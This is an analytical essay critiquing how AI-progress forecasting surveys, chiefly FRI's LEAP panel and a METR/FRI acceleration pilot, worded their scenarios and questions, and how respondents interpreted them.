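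FRI was aware of the problem. The quiz in the economic survey had five multiple-choice questions about the current state of AI and robotics, and Karger and colleagues asked respondents not to look up the answers. Besides the question about METR, one asked what fraction of software developers use AI (78.5%, according to a 2025 survey) and another asked how often people can tell AI images from human art (60%, where guessing would give 50%). Such a quiz can identify respondents who have an outdated picture of current AI, but well-informed people could still disagree about whether, say, AI can already do a competent assistant's work.

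For LEAP, FRI tested versions of the scenario question with a section on current capabilities. Murphy told Bouchard and Crisford that additions like this lengthen the survey, which also makes answers noisier. Crisford had proposed a separate question about the present level of AI, which would at least show how much of the disagreement about 2030 is about today. It would also help in comparing waves, because the scenarios have stayed the same while AI has improved a great deal. A panellist who reads the slow scenario in the summer of 2026 is comparing it with much better AI than a panellist did a year earlier. The slow scenario is now closer to the present, and AI has already passed it in software.

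One published LEAP rationale shows how a respondent can use a single measure of current AI to choose a whole scenario. The respondent reasoned that if METR's trend continues, AI will be able to do software tasks that take humans weeks or months by 2030, and that this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world". But the moderate scenario requires only jobs of up to five days. The rationale is consistent with two explanations: the respondent pictured more capable AI under "moderate" than FRI described, or expected other domains to lag enough that "moderate" was still the best overall match.

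### Labels and the missing option below "slow"

Bouchard and Crisford both worried that the scenarios anchor respondents, that is, pull their answers towards what they have just read. If a survey calls a scenario "slow" and puts it at the bottom of the scale, respondents may conclude that well-informed people expect at least this much progress. The middle option may then look like the sensible one. FRI's instructions say that "reasonable people may disagree" with its idea of slow, moderate and rapid, but respondents without firm views have little besides the scenarios to base their answers on.

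The label can also affect what respondents imagine. One superforecaster in the economic survey presumed that slow progress would come with lower spending on data centres, and considered how a collapse in AI spending would affect growth. The slow scenario includes no such collapse, and in it AI does half of all day-long freelance software jobs. The superforecaster may have inferred the collapse from the word "slow".

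Bouchard thought FRI had set its lowest scenario too high, and would have preferred one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031 or makes only modest progress. As evidence, Bouchard later cited a prediction from the forecasting website Metaculus that household robots able to do various chores would arrive only in mid-2032, well after the date of the slow scenario. But the slow scenario describes unimpressive robots that need occasional guidance even in a consistent environment, and Bouchard conceded that the comparison depends on how one interprets the scenario.

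Tereick thought the answers were evidence against a large framing effect. On average, experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one. (These are forecasts of how the panel will vote, which complicates their interpretation.) Tereick argued that if most experts had regarded the slow scenario as wildly ambitious, they would have given it far more, since it was the closest option to no progress. Bouchard replied that no result could count against this argument. If experts had given the slow scenario 95%, a defender could have said that the experts had seen through the framing. To measure a framing effect, researchers have to ask the question in at least two ways, as AI Impacts did with tasks and occupations.

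Bouchard is right that one version of a question isn't enough to measure the framing effect, but the answers still provide some evidence about its size. If most experts had agreed with Bouchard, the framing would have had to lower their forecasts for the slow scenario from nearly 100% to 28%. Tereick also pointed out that other LEAP questions allow respondents to forecast very low capabilities or very little impact. An effect that large should have produced a visible mismatch between those answers and the scenario answers, unless the framing had distorted both. Bouchard had looked for a way to compare the two sets of answers but found a one-to-one comparison difficult. An enormous effect is therefore unlikely, but a shift of five or ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Murphy said that FRI was testing framing within LEAP.

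The economic survey contained a more obvious anchor, because Karger and colleagues showed respondents the preliminary averages from 361 LEAP experts before respondents gave their own figures. The table compares those averages with the averages of the figures economists in the survey then gave.

| Scenario | LEAP average shown to respondents | Economists' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 29.8% | 38.6% |
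| Moderate | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Rapid | 22.3% | 14.0% |

The figures for the moderate scenario are almost the same, as one would expect if the economists had started from the LEAP averages they were shown. But they also moved more than eight points from rapid to slow, so they didn't simply copy those averages. Because no group answered before seeing the averages, nobody can tell how far the economists' own views were from the figures they gave.

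### Does "best match" solve the problem?

Murphy's main defence was that respondents only had to choose the best match. A world in which AI stalls is closer to the slow scenario than to the other two, so it counts as slow, and a world that goes beyond the rapid scenario counts as rapid. Murphy thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The question was meant for the middle of the range, and other LEAP questions cover more extreme outcomes. Adding scenarios would make the survey more complete but also longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Murphy added that some people at FRI find the scenario questions much less convincing than the others in the survey.

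This rule works for sorting futures, since even respondents who expect stagnation have an answer to choose. But as Bouchard replied, it doesn't address anchoring, because a respondent can understand the rule and still take the three descriptions as a hint about what is normal.

The rule also makes the slow category very broad. It includes the AI that FRI describes, AI that never gets past its 2025 level, and everything in between. When respondents later forecast economic growth in the slow scenario, some may assume the AI that FRI describes, while others may consider the whole category. Someone like Bouchard, who thinks that even the slow scenario describes too much progress, would put nearly all the probability on futures with less progress than FRI describes. The instruction to choose the best match places those futures in the slow category but doesn't specify which future to assume when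 forecasting growth.

The argument about burden is stronger for some questions than for others. Tereick accepted that FRI could have offered an option for progress slower than in all three scenarios. For the question about probabilities, this option would take one line, since "less progress than in the slow scenario" needs no further description. In the economic survey, a fourth scenario would also have required two more forecasts for each economic outcome, one for 2030 and one for 2050, and the survey already took about eight hours.

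### Two best matches from the same facts

Readers who agree about every capability can still choose different scenarios, because FRI doesn't say how much weight to give each domain. The scenarios describe the end of 2030, but AI in late 2026 is a convenient test of whether readers apply them the same way.

Give each domain 1 point if AI is at the slow level, 2 if it is at the moderate level and 3 if it is at the rapid level. Suppose two readers agree on these scores:

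- **Research: 2.** In mathematics, AI is beyond the moderate scenario's incremental advances, given the open problems it solved in 2026. In sciences that depend on physical experiments, people still run most laboratories. A score of 2 is a compromise.
- **Software: 1.5.** AI agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is beyond the slow level. They can't yet be trusted with almost all jobs of up to five days, as the moderate scenario requires.
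- **Driving: 1.** Robo-taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but they can't go everywhere that a human driver can.
- **Household robots: 1.** Robots don't do the washing-up in any home at human speed. Even a total failure in this domain would score 1, as there is no lower option.

The first reader weights the four domains equally. The second cares more about cognitive work and gives research and software 40% of the weight each, and driving and household robots 10% each.

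| | Research | Software | Driving | Household robots | Weighted score | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed score | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | | |
| First reader's weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.375 | Slow |
| Second reader's weights | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1.6 | Moderate |

The two readers agree on all the facts but choose different scenarios. If research and software get equal weight, the result changes from slow to moderate once their combined weight exceeds two thirds.

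The second reader's weights can come from treating all indicators equally, as well as from personal preference. Karger and colleagues define the scenarios with five indicators, and only robotics, which covers both driving and household robots, isn't cognitive. A reader who gives each indicator 20% therefore gives cognitive work 80%, as the second reader does. Equal weighting leads to slow when applied to the four domains in the table, but to moderate when applied to the indicators, with research and software standing in for the four cognitive ones.

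Readers can also disagree about the scores. A reader who thinks the results in mathematics already amount to doing years of research in weeks could give research a 3. The closest scenario is then moderate under both sets of weights, with scores of about 1.6 and 2.0. If that reader also gives research 80% of the weight, software 10% and each of the others 5%, the score rises to 2.65 and the closest scenario is rapid.

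Few respondents will do this arithmetic, which also treats the uneven steps between scenarios as equal. But anyone who picks a best match has to weigh the domains somehow. The choice of weights would not affect the answer if AI advanced at the same pace in every domain, and it matters more when progress is uneven. Karger and colleagues found that the most common departure was faster cognitive progress with slower robotics, and in that kind of future two careful readers are most likely to disagree about which scenario has come true.

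## Were respondents answering the question that was asked?

In LEAP's first wave, respondents answered a panel-share question, forecasting what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario rather than choosing one themselves. FRI asked, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as best matching the general level of AI progress. Respondents had to understand the scenarios, form a view about AI and then predict how a few hundred other people would vote, so someone who understood the scenarios perfectly could still mispredict the vote.

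In their first report, in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But 23% was the average answer to the question about votes. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out its consequences in a post that December.

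### Belief, verdict and share

The post by titotal separates three questions that people easily confuse:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What percentage of panelists will answer "rapid"?

In the survey, FRI asked respondents what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The main text of the report presented the results as if FRI had asked for the probability of rapid progress, and two footnotes described them as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

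Take a respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. To keep the example simple, titotal treats every other future as "not rapid". The respondent thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of saying "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of saying it even if progress isn't. The panel can therefore reach that verdict in two ways:

- Progress is rapid and the panel says so: 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207
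- Progress isn't rapid but the panel says it is: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154

The total is 0.361, so this respondent should give a 36% chance that the panel says "rapid", even though they believe rapid progress itself has a 23% chance. A gap can appear even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid". If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress is rapid, the total is still 28%.

To calculate the percentage of panelists, titotal imagines a panel of 57. The respondent expects 49 of them to say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't, so the probability-weighted average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37% of the panel. The post gives 20 panelists and 35%, which fit 51 and 11 better. Those are 90% and 20% of 57, rounded down, so titotal probably used the percentages from the earlier example, though the difference doesn't affect the argument.

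The 36% and the 37% are close only because the two examples have similar inputs. Suppose a respondent is certain that 60% of panelists will choose "moderate" and 40% "rapid". The expected share for "rapid" is 40%, but the probability that "rapid" will be the most common answer is zero. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard compares this to an election, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is not the same as giving them a 55% chance of winning.

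### Which answer gets the best score?

Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all volcanologists will agree on whether it has, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard thought someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance would have to answer 100%, and someone who gives it a 49% chance would have to answer 0%. Researchers couldn't work out either person's probability from such answers.

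The best answer depends on how researchers score the forecast. If they penalise the absolute error, meaning the distance between the forecast and the result, Bouchard is right. If they penalise the square of that distance, the best answer is 51%, the respondent's probability.

The panel of 57 shows why. The table gives the penalty that the respondent should expect, on average, for three possible answers.

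| Answer | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 panelists | 8.3 | 298 |
| 21.3 panelists | 12.8 | 230 |
| 49 panelists | 27.7 | 998 |

Under absolute error, raising the answer from 13 to 14 has a 23% chance of bringing it one panelist closer to the result and a 77% chance of taking it one panelist further away. The odds are the same at every step up to 49, so the respondent should stay at 13, the median of their beliefs. In general, the median is best under absolute error because at any other point the result is more likely to lie on one side than the other, and the forecaster can reduce the expected error by moving that way.

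Squaring makes the penalty for large misses much larger. If the result turns out to be 49, answering 14 instead of 13 reduces the penalty from 36² to 35², a drop of 71. If the result is 13, the same change adds only 1. Weighted by their probabilities, the drop is about 16 and the increase 0.77, so 14 has a much lower expected penalty than 13. As the answer rises further, the drop shrinks and the increase grows until the two balance at 21.3, the mean.

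Murphy and colleagues score point estimates, such as a forecast share, by squared error, and say that reporting one's average belief gives the best expected score. They also warn that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts. In the example, 21 is never exactly right. If only the closest forecast won a prize and everyone else answered 21, a respondent who answered 13 would win 77% of the time.

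Squared-error scoring provides some support for FRI's original wording. If respondents expect the whole panel to recognise the right scenario, and they report the mean of their forecast, the share they report for a scenario equals the probability they give it. The volcano question nearly meets the first condition because an eruption is hard to miss, but the scenario question doesn't, because careful readers can disagree about which scenario fits best.

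### What a forecast share of 23% could mean

The calculation can also run backwards, from the share to the belief. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, then:

expected share = *p* × (share who say "rapid" if it is) + (1 − *p*) × (share who say "rapid" if it isn't)

The next table gives the solutions for *p*, assuming that respondents answered the question as FRI worded it. The first row describes a perfect panel, and the last describes one reluctant to call anything rapid.

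| Say "rapid" if progress is rapid | Say "rapid" if it isn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The same answer could therefore come from someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely or from someone who gives it one chance in three. titotal says the share matches the respondent's belief only if the respondent trusts the panel completely, which is slightly too strict because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. If 90% of panelists would recognise rapid progress when it happened and 3% would see it when it hadn't, a respondent who gives it a 23% chance would still expect a share of 23%. But readers of the survey can't tell whether respondents expected the mistakes to cancel.

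The formula also assumes that progress in 2030 either is rapid or isn't, so that panelists who vote the other way are mistaken. But if progress is uneven, a well-informed panel may split because its members weight the domains differently. A respondent could be certain of such a future and still forecast that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid". The forecaster David Mathers interpreted the answers this way in a comment on Bouchard's post, saying that someone who expects about one in four panelists to choose "rapid" is predicting a world near the upper end of the moderate scenario.

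A forecast share also doesn't show how confident the respondent is in it. Bouchard gave the example of two people who both answer that 30% of panelists will choose "slow", although one is 51% sure of this figure and the other is 99% sure. FRI often asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which would distinguish the two, but here it asked for only one number per scenario.

### Signs that respondents misread the question

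Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question takes up three and a half pages of the report's appendix, nearly all of them about the scenarios. titotal points out that nothing at the end reminds respondents what they have to forecast.

The instructions are also inconsistent. The question is about other panelists' future choices, but before the scenarios, respondents read an instruction to select the one that "you feel best represents your views". A respondent who followed that instruction would think about their own opinion. The mistake wouldn't be visible in the answers, because probabilities and shares both have to add up to 100%.

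The most direct evidence is a comment by Mathers. According to titotal, Mathers is a superforecaster and admitted to misreading the question. In the comment, Mathers apologises to Bouchard for thinking the figures were the chance that a scenario would win a plurality of the panel (more votes than any other), "even though I was one of the forecasters", and concludes that the question was probably too confusing to be useful. This shows that a panelist misdescribed the question afterwards. The comment doesn't include Mathers's survey answer or how Mathers understood the question when giving it, so titotal's summary goes a little further than the comment.

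The report also described the question in several ways. Besides the versions in the main text and the footnotes, there was one in the executive summary, which called it a forecast of "whether the average LEAP panelist will say" that progress was slow, moderate or rapid. titotal argues that if the people who wrote the question could slip between these versions, many respondents probably did too. That seems a fair inference, although people summarising a long report may be less careful with the wording than respondents with the question in front of them.

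Some rationales also suggest that respondents were forecasting AI progress itself rather than how panelists would vote. One expert wrote, "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged". Another argued that events since the release of ChatGPT didn't justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years, and a third thought recent progress could lead to highly autonomous systems. None of these passages is about the panelists' vote. This is weak evidence, because a respondent who forecasts the vote also has to start from a view about AI, and Murphy and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate disagreement about AI.

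Many panelists can misread a question even when it includes background information and detailed resolution criteria. In the third wave, FRI asked what percentage of weekly instructional hours American school students would spend using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues excluded the answers from their analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation", explaining that forecasters had adopted "opposing interpretations". So FRI did look for misreadings and was willing to discard a question when it found them. It kept the panel-share question, where a misreading is harder to spot because an answer of 20% looks reasonable whether the respondent meant a probability or a share.

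A substantial number of respondents probably answered a different question from the one FRI asked, but the evidence doesn't show how many. The published average of 23% is probably a mixture of beliefs about AI and forecasts of a vote.

### Why FRI asked about the panel

FRI wanted to be able to score the answers, which would be impossible if people disagreed in 2030 about which scenario came true. To get a definite result, FRI plans to ask the LEAP panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches AI progress, and can then compare every forecast with the vote count. If the panel no longer exists, FRI will recruit a similar group of experts.

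Respondents therefore have to forecast the votes of people who may not be on the panel yet. FRI did tell them that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% industry experts and 10% economists. Among the experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, the shares were 22%, 35%, 22% and 20%, respectively. The difference probably matters little, because these groups gave very similar forecasts.

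Scoring also lets FRI pay for accuracy, which should encourage respondents to think harder and report what they really expect. But in this wave FRI also asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of past technologies such as credit cards, electricity or agriculture, and said it would never resolve that question. Instead, it asked respondents for their true beliefs and offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful rationales. FRI could have done the same for the probability of rapid progress.

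Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, gave titotal another reason, which is that a panel's collective judgment deserves more trust than any one expert's. Karger imagines a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario whatever happens. Bob's own verdict is uninformative, but he may still be able to predict what the other experts will say, and FRI can reward him for accuracy.

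This works for predicting the panel, but less well for learning what experts believe about AI. As titotal replied, one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. One forecaster may answer 50% because they think rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will recognise it, while another may answer 50% because they expect the panel to vote at random.

A commenter on titotal's post added another defence, that researchers sometimes ask what other people think because respondents may hesitate to state an unpopular view as their own. A panelist who worries that a high forecast will seem excitable may find it easier to attribute that forecast to colleagues. But this technique works best when people project their own views onto others, whereas Karger wants Bob to keep his own view out of his estimate of what others think. An answer that did what Karger wants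 would not be good evidence of the respondent's private opinion.

### The correction and the main findings

FRI accepted two corrections to its report. Bouchard objected that the report left out the words "best matching", which made 23% look like the probability of the rapid scenario itself. Murphy agreed to add them but at first defended calling the figures probabilities, arguing that FRI was relying on the judgment of a crowd. After further discussion with titotal, FRI also changed its description of the number. By early December 2025, the report stated that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. FRI made the same change to its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum.

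The new sentence describes the question correctly, but it may not describe what respondents meant by their answers. If half of them gave their own probability of rapid progress, the new wording misdescribes their answers, and the old wording misdescribed everyone else's.

Karger told titotal that the error has no large effect on the results, because the report has five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. This seems right. The 23% mainly supports the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Murphy and colleagues also based that finding on forecasts about white-collar jobs and difficult mathematics. In the table of implied beliefs, the probability of rapid progress ranges from 4% to 33%, far below the confidence some company leaders have expressed. Three of the four rows give 23% or less, so correcting for the panel could easily widen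 the gap.

The error matters more to someone who wants the number itself. Of the report's 18 questions, titotal counts only two to five about AI progress in a broad sense, and this one comes closest to asking whether AI will soon transform the world. FRI mentioned the question twice in its announcement. Readers often take a single figure from a long report, and "a 23% chance of rapid progress" is an obvious choice.

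FRI also used the LEAP averages in its later survey on the economic effects of AI, where respondents saw them before giving their own figures for the three scenarios. Karger and colleagues present the respondents' figures as probabilities and use them that way in their calculations. But the LEAP averages came from the question about votes, so anyone who adjusted their own probability towards them was moving towards a different kind of number.

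The distinction affects the economic results because an unconditional forecast should equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance but expects one panelist in ten to get the answer wrong either way. The economist would then expect 14% of panelists to choose "rapid" (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). If they forecast growth of 6% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, their unconditional forecast should be 2.2%. A researcher who mistook the 14% share for a probability would calculate almost 2.6% and might conclude that the economist was inconsistent.

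### Asking about the world and the panel separately

As a replacement, titotal proposes a set of three questions:

- What are the chances that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid?
- What are the chances that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress is in fact rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (Respondents would answer this for the other scenarios too.)

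Seeing the questions side by side would make respondents less likely to mistake one for another. FRI could score the question about the panel's most common answer as soon as the panel votes. The question about percentages is harder to score than titotal suggests, because someone has to decide whether progress was rapid. FRI could let each respondent decide in 2030, but respondents would then have a reason to choose the scenario that made their earlier forecasts look best.

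The question about percentages also doesn't cover which wrong scenario panelists will choose. If a respondent says that 90% of panelists will recognise rapid progress and 80% will recognise moderate progress, the 20% who miss moderate progress could choose either of the other scenarios, so we don't know how many will mistake it for rapid progress. Those mistakes matter a lot when rapid progress is unlikely. In the first worked example, they contributed 15 of the 36 percentage points.

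A simpler change would be to keep the original question and add one line before it asking for the respondent's own probability of each scenario. This would take little extra time, since respondents have to read the descriptions anyway. FRI could score the forecast of the vote and publish the probabilities as the experts' beliefs. A large gap between the two would show what respondents thought of the panel.

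The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since asked a question to be settled by a panel in a form that is easier to understand. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI asked respondents for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Respondents still had to predict a vote, but those who entered a probability were at least giving the kind of number that FRI asked for.

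## What do respondents assume when a condition leaves things open?

Even respondents who understand a scenario perfectly and answer the question FRI asked have to fill in most of the details themselves. AI companies might reach the level of the rapid scenario in a boom or a recession, with or without a war over chip factories. A conditional forecast averages over all these futures, so respondents have to decide how the condition came about, what else is true at the time, and what happens next.

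Respondents may make different assumptions about government policy. Karger and colleagues found that some respondents to the economic survey expected rapid progress to make a universal basic income inevitable. The median economist thought that paying every American adult $1,000 a month would lower labour force participation by two percentage points in 2030. The slow and rapid forecasts for that year differ by 2.2 points. Two economists who picture the same AI could therefore disagree by nearly that much just because only one assumes the payments.

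### Learning that progress is rapid and making it rapid

The difference between the rapid and slow forecasts includes both AI's effect on the economy and everything else that tends to come with rapid progress. Suppose an economist sees a 20% chance of a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. The war would hold growth to 0.5% a year and rule out rapid progress. If there is no war, the economist gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% without it.

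If progress is rapid, there can't have been a war, so the growth forecast is 3.5%. If it isn't rapid, the chance of war rises from 20% to 25%, and the forecast is 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2%. The two forecasts differ by 1.5 points, although rapid progress adds only one point to growth. The other half-point comes from learning that there was no war. Speeding up AI wouldn't add that half-point, because it wouldn't prevent the war.

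Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote about jobs. The median economist forecast that 55.0% of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050 with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress. Among about 270 million people, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn in the footnote that rapid-progress worlds probably differ from slow-progress worlds in other ways too, so the gap is not "a cleanly identified causal effect" of AI capabilities. In the abstract, they leave out this warning and describe the 10 million jobs as "attributable to AI".

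For policies, the economic survey did ask about causal effects. Karger and colleagues told respondents to ignore the political and other conditions in which a government might adopt a policy such as a job guarantee, and to estimate only what the policy itself would do. The instruction matters because Congress is more likely to pass a job guarantee in a slump, so someone told only that it had passed one would expect a weak economy. A similar instruction for AI progress would be hard to follow because rapid progress needs chips, electricity and money, and respondents can hardly imagine it without some of these causes. They can easily imagine Congress passing a law while everything else stays the same.

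### What "three times faster" meant in the METR pilot

In 2025 METR and FRI ran a pilot survey on what would happen if AI took over AI research. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become at least three times faster, and whether this would have extreme effects on society. The experts had done technical research on AI or had experience forecasting it. One had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR notes that these experts don't represent AI experts in general.

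METR and FRI defined "three times faster" using effective compute as the unit of progress, which combines the computing power behind a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose the developers of an older model tried to match a newer one using only the algorithms of their own time, with about three months to adapt them to a larger computer. The growth in effective compute between the two models is the factor by which those developers would have to increase their computing power. For example, if the newer model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

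The survey asked for the probability that "before 2029, there is a two-year period" in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress that used to take a year would then take four months.

Because this growth compounds, the threshold is higher than a reader may assume from "3X". Suppose effective compute grew tenfold each year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold overall. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year. A respondent who instead tripled the yearly factor to thirtyfold would have a far smaller acceleration in mind.

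The last two-year period that can count begins in January 2027, so an acceleration that starts in 2028 would have to be much more than threefold to qualify. METR's introduction describes the acceleration slightly differently, as each year bringing as much progress as the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. The two descriptions match only if AI progressed as fast in those three years as it did on average between 2018 and 2024.

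METR and FRI also had to decide when two models count as performing equally well. No single benchmark can compare models that differ so much in ability. Earlier research had often used a model's accuracy at predicting text, but that measure doesn't reflect the later training that produces reasoning models. The pilot instead relied on a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value.

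This makes economic value part of the definition of progress. A respondent who keeps the panel in mind will picture AI quickly becoming far more valuable, while one who mainly remembers the word "compute" may picture bigger data centres and more efficient code. METR reports that some rationales suggest participants interpreted the concepts differently, despite the effort put into defining them.

Summaries drop the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the question as being about whether six years of "advancement" could happen in two, so readers must decide for themselves what counts as advancement.

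### What the condition told each group

The table gives the median probability of a threefold acceleration, first without any condition and then assuming that AI does better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' median more than doubled, while the experts' hardly moved. The experts may have already expected AI to do this well. If they were almost certain of it, the condition would have changed their forecasts very little. They may also have thought that AI could reach this level without speeding up progress much.

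The second view has good reasons behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that automating more AI research may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. METR itself says that this pace already requires growth in investment that may be unsustainable. A respondent could therefore imagine AI taking over research projects just as spending levels off, so that progress continues at about the same speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes other obstacles. Laboratories may lack the computing power to run all the experiments that AI proposes, or people may still have to do the parts of research that AI does badly. Companies could also keep human researchers after AI becomes able to replace them. A condition about what AI can do in a test does not specify whether any of these things happen.

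The experts' forecasts changed much more under a stronger condition, in which a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Assuming that AI beats people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, changed neither group's forecasts much, because many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. One participant pointed out that RE-Bench captures little of the originality and open-ended planning that research requires.

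METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This is true if AI turns out to be able to, since the gap between the medians shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. But the unconditional forecast is an average of the forecasts with and without such AI. Suppose both groups gave it a 40% chance. To be consistent, the superforecasters would have to lower their forecast to about 1% if it failed to arrive (0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 1.3 = 8), while the experts would stay close to 20%. The disagreement would then be larger than before. (The calculation is rough because it treats medians as if they were one person's beliefs.)

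### Why the two groups disagreed about society

The pilot also asked about four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them didn't close.

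The rationales show that the two groups understood the condition differently. According to METR, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, which they expected to change energy consumption massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes or disasters, because of physical and technical barriers and because people would intervene.

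Different readings of the condition can't explain the initial gap between experts and superforecasters, because their unconditional forecasts, which didn't require anyone to interpret an acceleration, already differed by a factor of at least 36. The reading does matter once respondents assume an acceleration, but arithmetic suggests that its effect is limited. Suppose everyone agreed that an event has a 40% chance if there is AGI and almost none otherwise. An expert who takes the acceleration to mean AGI answers 40%. A superforecaster who thinks it implies a 50% chance of AGI answers 20%, and one who thinks it implies only a 10% chance still answers 4%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts by very little in absolute terms, so they must also have disagreed with the experts about what AGI would do, as their rationales indicate.

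Medians can exaggerate a split between groups. If six of the ten superforecasters assumed there was no AGI and put the risk near zero, the median would be near zero even if the other four agreed entirely with the experts. METR warns that some of its medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

METR found that the relative changes in the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were similar, which suggests that their reading of the condition was not the main cause. If the experts had taken the acceleration to mean AGI and the superforecasters had taken it to mean something much more modest, the experts' forecasts should have risen by a much larger factor. This is weak evidence, because a forecast that starts at 18% can't rise sixfold, while one that starts at 0.5% can rise two-hundredfold.

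Respondents may also have assumed different causes of the acceleration. Effective compute can grow because companies build more computers or because they find better algorithms, but only building computers directly uses more energy. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements to models after their initial training were the most likely to speed up. More computers alone would not double the world's energy consumption in a year. Karger and colleagues put AI's share of US electricity at about 1% in 2024, and even in the rapid scenario the median economist expected only 7.4% in 2030. For energy consumption to double, AI would have to transform the rest of the economy, for example by building factories and robots on an enormous scale.

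Whether faster AI progress could change energy consumption depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI algorithms more efficient, from the broad capabilities needed for most valuable work. AI could rapidly get better at improving AI and remain mediocre at running a steelworks. A superforecaster who pictured this could accept that AI progress had accelerated and see no reason for energy consumption to change. But the pilot's definition largely excludes that future, because the panel compares models by their economic value. The superforecaster would therefore be misreading the condition, not only expressing a different opinion about the world.

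Most of the gap probably reflects real disagreement about what AGI would do and how often unprecedented events happen. The different readings may have widened it, but 18 participants are too few to tell by how much.

### From a 2030 scenario to a 2050 forecast

FRI's scenarios don't describe anything after 2030, but respondents to the economic survey also had to forecast growth in the late 2040s. The table gives their median forecasts of annual economic growth in the rapid-progress scenario.

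| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

To make the later forecast, respondents had to assume something about AI progress in the 2030s and 2040s. Cunningham and colleagues show how widely the possibilities differ. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. This may make further improvements harder to find, because researchers have already found the easy ones, but it also produces more capable AI, which can help with the search. For small changes, the total effect on the rate of discovery is:

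total effect = direct effect of better algorithms + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery)

If the total is more than 1%, progress keeps speeding up even with the same number of researchers and computers. If it is exactly 1%, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is less, progress gradually dwindles. The effects can change over time, so acceleration may not last.

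Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents launched is 9%, and it has been rising. A respondent who assumes the rapid scenario has to guess this figure for a world where AI does years of research in weeks.

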